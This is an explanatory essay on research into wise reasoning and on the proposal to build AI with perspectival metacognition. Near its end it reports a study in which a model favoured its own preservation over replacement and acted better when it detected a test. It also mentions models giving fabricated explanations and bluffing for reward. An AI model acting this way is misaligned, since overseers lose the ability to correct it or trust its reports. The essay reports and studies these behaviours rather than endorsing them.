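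A prompt just before a task may have no lasting effect. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) tested whether regular practice would carry over to new conflicts. In their first experiment, 149 Canadians, most of them students, kept a diary for four weeks. Each day they wrote about a social event if a suitable one had occurred. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to write about themselves by name and in the third person ("Chris thinks…") and 72 to write as "I". People completed about nine of these entries on average.

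Before and after the four weeks, participants came to the laboratory and wrote about a recent conflict, with no instruction about pronouns. Coders who didn't know each participant's group scored the essays. Wise reasoning increased in the third-person group and stayed about the same in the first-person group, and the difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = .007). But the groups' final scores did not differ significantly (p = .32), because the third-person group had started slightly behind. The result therefore gives only limited support to the claim that training increases wisdom.

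The second experiment was larger and shorter. American and Canadian online workers kept a diary for a week, and the final sample was 406 people. One group was told to write in the third person, one was told to write in the first person, and one was given no instruction about pronouns. All three groups improved, but the third-person group improved most and finished ahead of both others (p = .045 for each comparison). The final differences were small, equivalent to a correlation of about .08.

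The experiments are reasonable evidence that the practice has a small effect. How long the effect lasts is uncertain, since participants wrote the final essays a week after the diary in the first experiment and a day after it in the second. Every group kept a diary, so the improvement in all three groups of the second experiment could be due to writing, taking the test twice or something else. The researchers want independent replications, and note that they studied only conflicts between individuals in English-speaking North America. Both experiments also scored what participants wrote about a conflict, which may differ from what they did during it.

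### Wise reasoning and wise behaviour

This last gap is central to Glück's objection that the common wisdom model describes wise reasoning better than wise behaviour. After more than twenty years of studying wisdom, Glück can give an answer about a difficult life problem that would probably score highly. But in some family conflicts and long meetings, Glück yells and slams doors, or wants to. Thinking about a fictitious person's problem only shows what people are capable of when they are calm.

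Emotion can also interfere with reflection afterwards. A mother may find it less painful to blame puberty for an argument with her teenage daughter, but to learn from it, she may have to ask how she made it worse and whether her hopes for her daughter distort how she sees her. In earlier research by Glück and Nic Weststrate, people who explored their bad experiences in this way tended to score higher on wisdom, while people who gave those experiences a happy ending tended to have higher well-being.

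In 2022 the two of them proposed an integrative model of wise behaviour. Its cognitive side includes knowledge about life, metacognition and self-reflection. Its non-cognitive side includes emotion regulation, concern for others and an exploratory orientation, meaning a willingness to look openly at a difficult experience. In a hard situation, these non-cognitive qualities determine how much of the cognitive side a person can use. Suppose a manager gives colleagues excellent advice about conflicts but can't control his temper. When an employee criticizes him in front of the team, he shouts before he can use any of his knowledge. A calm and kind colleague without that knowledge wouldn't handle the situation wisely either.

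This would explain why people reason better about their friends' problems, which usually stir up less emotion. It could also explain the low correlations between measures, since a questionnaire about compassion and an interview about a stranger's dilemma capture different requirements of wise behaviour. Glück and Weststrate also count behaviour as wise even when it fails, because some situations cannot be resolved well.

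The model addresses Glück's objection better than a longer list of reasoning skills would. So far, though, its main support is that it fits earlier findings. A stronger test would be to measure both sides in the same people and then observe them in conflicts of varying intensity. Emotion regulation should matter more as the conflict intensifies.

Grossmann doubts that strong emotion is the main obstacle to wise reasoning. He, Dorfman and Oakes cite research in which intense emotion did not necessarily make reasoning less wise. In the year-long study, distress preceded higher scores. But those scores came three months later, when people may have calmed down, whereas Glück and Weststrate are concerned with what people do while they are still angry.

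### Wiser people and wiser societies

Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes extend the argument about situations to whole societies. They call their view social-ecological because it treats culture, income and the people nearby as part of what produces wise reasoning. Young adults in Japan reasoned more wisely about social conflicts than young Americans did. Within the United States, people reported wiser reasoning about conflicts with others if they lived in poorer states or had less income and education. Grossmann and his colleagues suggest that people with few resources depend more on each other and so have more reason to handle quarrels well.

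That is plausible, but these are correlations, and the pattern for income and education held only for conflicts between individuals. People also reasoned more wisely when a conflict involved someone of higher status. A waiter who considers every side of a dispute with the restaurant's owner may do so out of wisdom or just because a fight is too risky.

If surroundings shape reasoning, improving individuals one at a time may not be the best way to improve a society. There is some evidence that it could make opposing groups feel warmer towards each other, but warmer feelings don't change the rules under which people compete. Brienza, Kung and Chao (2021), in *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts*, studied people on opposite sides of public conflicts in Hong Kong, the United States and Canada. Those who reported wiser reasoning about a conflict generally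 felt more warmly towards the other side, and in the studies that asked about both groups, they felt no less warmly towards their own.

In his October essay *A wiser society, one person at a time?*, Grossmann (2026) uses the term "trickle-up wisdom" for the hope that wise individuals will add up to a wise society. He noticed this hope while interviewing behavioural scientists for a podcast. When he asked what structural changes would help communities make wiser decisions, most guests talked about teaching individuals to manage their emotions or consider other perspectives. He thinks this risks the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is good for each member must be good for the group. For instance, saving money makes a household safer, but households that all cut their spending at once can cause a recession.

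His other example is his own laboratory. As a new professor, he tried to help his students survive a hard job market by focusing on their individual performance. They began to compete, hid their difficulties and stopped trusting each other. The laboratory studied intellectual humility, yet its members found it hard to admit mistakes or to point out his. He repaired this over several years by giving credit for helping and criticizing others, and by adding informal meetings where people could present half-finished ideas.

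The story shows how incentives can stop people from using skills they know well. It doesn't show that training individuals is useless, and the new arrangements may have worked partly because the students already valued humility. Grossmann also argues that programmes aimed at individuals can cost more than they seem to, because someone has to keep delivering them. That could apply to his own diary training if its effects fade. The essay cites the psychologist Donald Campbell's proposal to treat social reforms as experiments. Researchers could test Grossmann's idea this way by changing how some laboratories or companies give credit, leaving others unchanged, and comparing how readily people in each group admit their mistakes.

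## The argument for wise AI and how far the human theory supports it

*Imagining and building wise machines* applies the theory of perspectival metacognition to AI. Samuel Johnson and Grossmann wrote it with nine co-authors from psychology and computer science, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They posted a preprint in November 2024 and revised it in May 2025, and the final version appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. It is an opinion article and reports no new experiments.

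The argument has four steps. People need wisdom for intractable problems. They have many object-level strategies for such problems and use perspectival metacognition to choose among them. Current AI systems are weak at this metacognition. Improving it would therefore make AI more robust, explainable, cooperative and safe.

Johnson and colleagues became more cautious as they revised their paper. In the first preprint, they doubted that AI alignment (ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals their users intend) was a feasible or even desirable engineering goal. In the journal version, they say that wise social interaction may be needed "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment". They also narrowed their claim about what AI lacks from metacognition in general to perspectival metacognition, and gave less prominence to the moral half of the common wisdom model. The May 2025 revision listed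 the aims of that half in a table, but the journal version drops the table and covers concern for others in a short paragraph.

### From people to machines

AI systems face intractable problems. Johnson and colleagues point out that specifying a goal is one, because people leave many assumptions unspoken. For example, a woman who asks an AI assistant to clear her diary for Friday probably doesn't want it to cancel her chemotherapy.

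But machines may not need the same kind of wisdom. People use rules of thumb partly because their time and memory are limited, whereas a computer can compare far more wedding seating plans than any couple could. The authors accept that AI wisdom might therefore differ sharply from human wisdom. They also give two reasons to expect a resemblance. Computing costs money, and rules of thumb help when information is missing. The second reason seems stronger, since extra computing power can't supply facts that nobody has. It also can't determine how much money her children's relationship is worth to Willa.

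The evidence that perspectival metacognition manages people's other strategies is weaker than the authors' confidence suggests. Researchers studying wise reasoning score whether people show humility or consider other viewpoints, but they rarely observe people using those skills to choose between conflicting rules. If the skills form a network, as the year-long study of North American adults suggested, engineers can't assume that improving one will improve the rest.

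### How weak are current models?

Johnson and colleagues say that language models often make up an answer when they should admit ignorance. They also say that models struggle to understand their own goals and capabilities, as well as the strength of their evidence, a difficulty for which they cite Cash and colleagues' *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025). They acknowledge that models can monitor and control some of their internal activity and, on easier maths problems, can judge whether a step led in the right direction.

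The works they cite for these weaknesses date from 2024 and 2025, so the models are now old. Much of the research on AI metacognition also concerns confidence in answers that are right or wrong, which is ordinary metacognition. To measure perspectival metacognition, the authors propose adapting tasks psychologists use with people. Researchers would write new, detailed dilemmas, because a model may have seen the published ones in training. Human raters would score the model's reflections on criteria fixed in advance, or other models would if their scores agreed. Some dilemmas would concern the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

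Grossmann had already tried a rough version of this. David Robson's article *Dear AI* (2024) describes how Grossmann gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus prompts based on "Dear Abby" letters, and three research assistants scored the answers. In one letter, a newly married woman was arguing with her husband because he wanted them to go to bed at the same time. GPT-4 recommended an honest discussion and a compromise, or counselling if that failed, and called the husband's behaviour controlling. Its answer scored two out of three for recognizing possible change, for seeking compromise and for predicting a resolution. It scored zero for intellectual humility and for considering different perspectives.

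This pattern was fairly typical of both models. Grossmann's impression was that they did better than people on several features, but not on humility. Few scores of language models on wise-reasoning tasks have been published, and this exercise is the most direct test of the claim that AI is weak at wise reasoning. It supports the claim only in part. Grossmann called it "quick and dirty", and the prompts for people and models were not exactly the same. The scores suggest that a model can favour compromise without considering the husband's view, so models, like people, may have one of these skills without another.

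*CLASH* (2025) tested a related ability, judging high-stakes dilemmas from the perspectives of different characters. The characters' values clearly favoured one choice in some cases and left them torn in others. Models struggled to recognize when a character would be torn, and none excelled at both kinds of case. The task is close to viewpoint balancing, and the results are evidence of a real weakness. But the test scored the models' verdicts rather than how they reached them, which is what the theory is about.

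Models do much better at reading emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six models averaged 81 percent on five standard tests, compared with 56 percent for people in the original validation studies. That fits the argument that AI has good object-level strategies but lacks the means to manage them. However, the tests don't require anyone to manage conflicting strategies, so the result is equally consistent with AI having no such deficit.

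*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) appears to contradict the claim of weakness. Across nine model families, practical wisdom had the highest average score of five virtues, at 90.4 out of 100, and temperance had the lowest, at 76.9. But these scores come from a short questionnaire, so they show which answers models favour and little about how the models reason.

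Some of the weakness may come from models failing to use skills they already have. Johnson and colleagues cite work in which the prompt "could you be wrong?" led a model to bring up possible errors and biases that it had not mentioned before. Similarly, Grossmann found that people reasoned more wisely about a betrayal when they thought of themselves in the third person. If models already have the skills, developers mainly need to teach models when to use them.

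### The four promised benefits

A robust system gives similar answers to similar questions, avoids systematic errors and handles new situations. Better monitoring could plausibly help with all three. For example, a system that assesses loans might detect that it had applied different rules to two similar applicants, or lower its confidence when an applicant was unlike any in its data.

But more thinking doesn't always make a model more robust. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is often wrong. On some trick questions and simple physics problems, though, models sometimes started with the correct answer and abandoned it after further reasoning. Johnson and colleagues want systems to choose the right strategy for each problem, which includes knowing when to stop, so this finding doesn't refute their argument.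 But it does mean that developers can't make models more robust just by having them deliberate for longer.

Explainability depends on the unsettled question of whether people can observe some of their own reasoning and report it. They may instead see what they have done and infer a plausible reason, as co-author Nick Chater argues in *The Mind Is Flat*. The May 2025 revision stated that if people can observe their reasoning, explainability comes "for free" with metacognition. The journal version drops that phrase and cites evidence that language models make up explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. Metacognitive training could therefore make a model's explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

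To cooperate, partners have to understand each other, exchange reliable information and make promises they will keep. Metacognition helps with the first two. For example, a house buyer might use it to decide how far to trust a surveyor who has an excellent record but is the seller's cousin. Keeping promises takes more than metacognition. According to Johnson and colleagues, people do it partly because of punishment and reputation, and partly because of shame and guilt. They note that AI may not share an emotional system with humans, and better reasoning wouldn't make it feel guilt.

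The safety argument covers everyday failures as well as catastrophic ones. A tax assistant that recognizes an unfamiliar case can send the client to an accountant instead of giving bad advice. It is much harder to stop a powerful system from competently pursuing the wrong goal, and the paper proposes a different approach to alignment for that problem.

### Good strategies instead of the "right" values

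Johnson and colleagues ask whose values an AI should follow. Some people want a chatbot only to be accurate, while others also want it to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. People who agree that well-being matters may still disagree about whether to raise the average or the total. Values also change, so aligning AI with today's values could hold back moral progress. A system aligned with majority opinion in 1850 would probably have opposed votes for women.

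The authors therefore want to align AI with good object-level and metacognitive strategies. Their example is a bias toward inaction, in which a system avoids doing anything that risks harm according to any one of several norms, even if the norms conflict. To apply this rule, the system would need metacognition to learn what the conflicting views are and avoid overconfidence.

Suppose an elderly man falls at home and asks the AI that monitors his flat not to tell his daughter. Calling her would wrong him under a norm of respecting privacy, so a system with this bias would stay silent. But under a norm of protecting vulnerable people, staying silent could also harm him. The rule covers only actions, so it rules out calling her, regardless of which harm is greater. If it covered omissions too, it would rule out both options.

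The designers would also have to decide whose norms count. If anyone's norm can block an action, the system will do almost nothing, but if the designers leave some norms out, they are choosing values after all. The common wisdom model's three moral aims left the same choice open in the case of the stolen train ticket.

Even so, people who disagree about values may be able to agree on some procedures. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a theoretical proposal, recommends checking whether a request affects anyone besides the person making it and, before taking an action, whether it can be undone. The monitoring system can't take back a call to the daughter, but it could first ask the man whether he can stand up. Such procedures reduce how much people have to agree on, though they don't remove the need to choose values.

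Johnson and colleagues leave part of the job to institutions such as governments and markets, which already manage people's competing interests, ideally by directing them toward socially useful ends. They want societies to treat AI as a new type of agent within these institutions. People and machines could then keep adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

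This is consistent with Grossmann's view that a society of wise individuals isn't automatically wise. But institutions influence people largely through money, punishment and reputation. The authors don't explain what would have the same effect on an AI system, which can't be imprisoned and may not care about money.

### Training and redesigning the models

Developers usually train a model by rewarding its outputs. A model trained this way might copy a wise person's decisions without reasoning wisely, and Johnson and colleagues worry that it could please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest that developers could instead train a model first to select the right strategy, such as recognizing when to be humble, and then to carry out that strategy. Or developers could have the model give its strategy and its answer together, and reward it only when both are correct.

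A user might say that her brother won't repay a loan and ask whether to stop speaking to him. In the two-step scheme, the model would first learn to recognize that it has heard only one side, then learn to ask about the other. In the combined scheme, it would get no reward for asking about the brother's side if it had named the wrong strategy.

Either way, developers would be rewarding what the model writes. A model could learn to mention intellectual humility in the right places while something else determined its answer. An earlier version of the preprint suggested training models to defend their choices to wise people under "cross-examination", which would make such bluffing harder. The journal version suggests only judging whether a model's explanations are acceptable.

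The authors also consider that no amount of training may be enough, "just as no amount of language exposure will get a squirrel to talk". Language models produce text one word or part of a word at a time, and the later layers of the network don't feed back into the earlier ones. Their more speculative ideas for changing the design include:

- checkpoints that measure the system's uncertainty and, when its confidence is too low, make it pause and try again or seek outside verification
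- reliability ratings for sources of information, which fall when a source leads to errors or contradictions
- debates in which independently trained systems challenge an answer before anyone receives it

Checkpoints and reliability ratings work best when the right answer eventually becomes known. A wrong weather forecast can count against its source, but no later result will show whether Willa was right to put family before money. These proposals would therefore mostly improve ordinary metacognition. Debate is closer to perspectival metacognition because it introduces other viewpoints, although systems trained on similar data may have the same blind spots.

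Researchers are starting to pursue the programme. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026), a position paper on generative AI, cites Grossmann and Johnson's work. Grossmann's Wisdom & Culture Lab has advertised for a researcher to study how advanced AI can recognize when its reasoning may be wrong or its confidence unwarranted. That description, too, is closer to ordinary metacognition than to balancing viewpoints.

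### What happens to the moral half

Moral grounding is half of the 2020 model, but none of these proposals involves directly training a system to have moral aims. Johnson and colleagues mostly hope that concern for others will accompany wise metacognition. They point out that people who reason wisely are more oriented toward the common good, and suggest that wise AI might be too.

The human evidence for this is modest, since the nine-country study found only a weak link between wise reasoning and giving. Any such link in people may also depend on things machines lack, such as guilt or a childhood among other people. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Johnson compares AI to a child genius and says nobody would give a toddler the nuclear codes, however smart. But even a toddler with excellent metacognition would be a bad choice, because toddlers also lack self-control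 and mature concern for others.

Some AI safety researchers object, citing the orthogonality thesis, that any level of ability can serve any goal. The journal article defines wisdom as a set of abilities, so the thesis seems to apply to wisdom too. An AI could be excellent at perspectival metacognition and use it the way the fraudster used it on the widower. Such a system would not be wise under the 2020 definition, but it would be just as dangerous.

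However, the thesis is only about what is possible, not what is likely. Language models learn from human writing, where people who consider every side of a quarrel may often also be kind. Training a model to have one of these qualities might therefore tend to bring out the other.

Johnson and colleagues respond to the worry that AI wisdom might differ from human wisdom in ways that harm people, though they don't name the thesis. They argue that building wise AI is riskier than halting all AI progress but clearly better than the present course of increasing capabilities without wise metacognition. This is reasonable if the main danger is incompetence, but better planning and a better understanding of people could make a system with bad goals more dangerous. The comparison also leaves out the option of working on metacognition and values together.

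The journal version adds that, in the medium term, AI will remain a tool for human use and will not act autonomously. This reply has become less plausible since publication, and it is hard to reconcile with the article's opening, which warns that AI systems increasingly act as agents. The article also predicts that robustness, explainability, cooperation and safety will reinforce each other. A system that explains itself well may earn people's trust, but fraudsters also benefit from trust. The article lists the possible malicious use of wise AI as an open question.

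### From good advice to good conduct

To test the authors' hope directly, researchers would have to improve a model's perspectival metacognition without changing its values, then check whether it treated people better. The available experiments are relevant, but they don't isolate metacognition in this way.

Models can already give moral advice that people rate highly. Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 online evaluators compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column. Scientific American reported that the evaluators rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The advice was for other people, and humans tend to reason best when advising others.

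*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looked instead at choices that affect the model itself, using dilemmas about being replaced by a successor. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a bias toward its own preservation in 69.8 percent of cases at its low reasoning setting and 54.8 percent at its medium setting. More reasoning therefore reduced the bias, although the study did not measure whether the model was considering other perspectives. Reasoning models also sometimes detected signs that the dilemma was a test, and they showed much less bias when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not think it is being tested.

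The models also faced test dilemmas rather than a real replacement. Glück's objection to the common wisdom model applies here too, since people who reason wisely about a hypothetical conflict may still slam the door during a real one. A benchmark of written dilemmas would have the same limitation. Johnson and colleagues accept that nothing can replace seeing how AI systems behave in the real world, so they want society to adopt these systems slowly.
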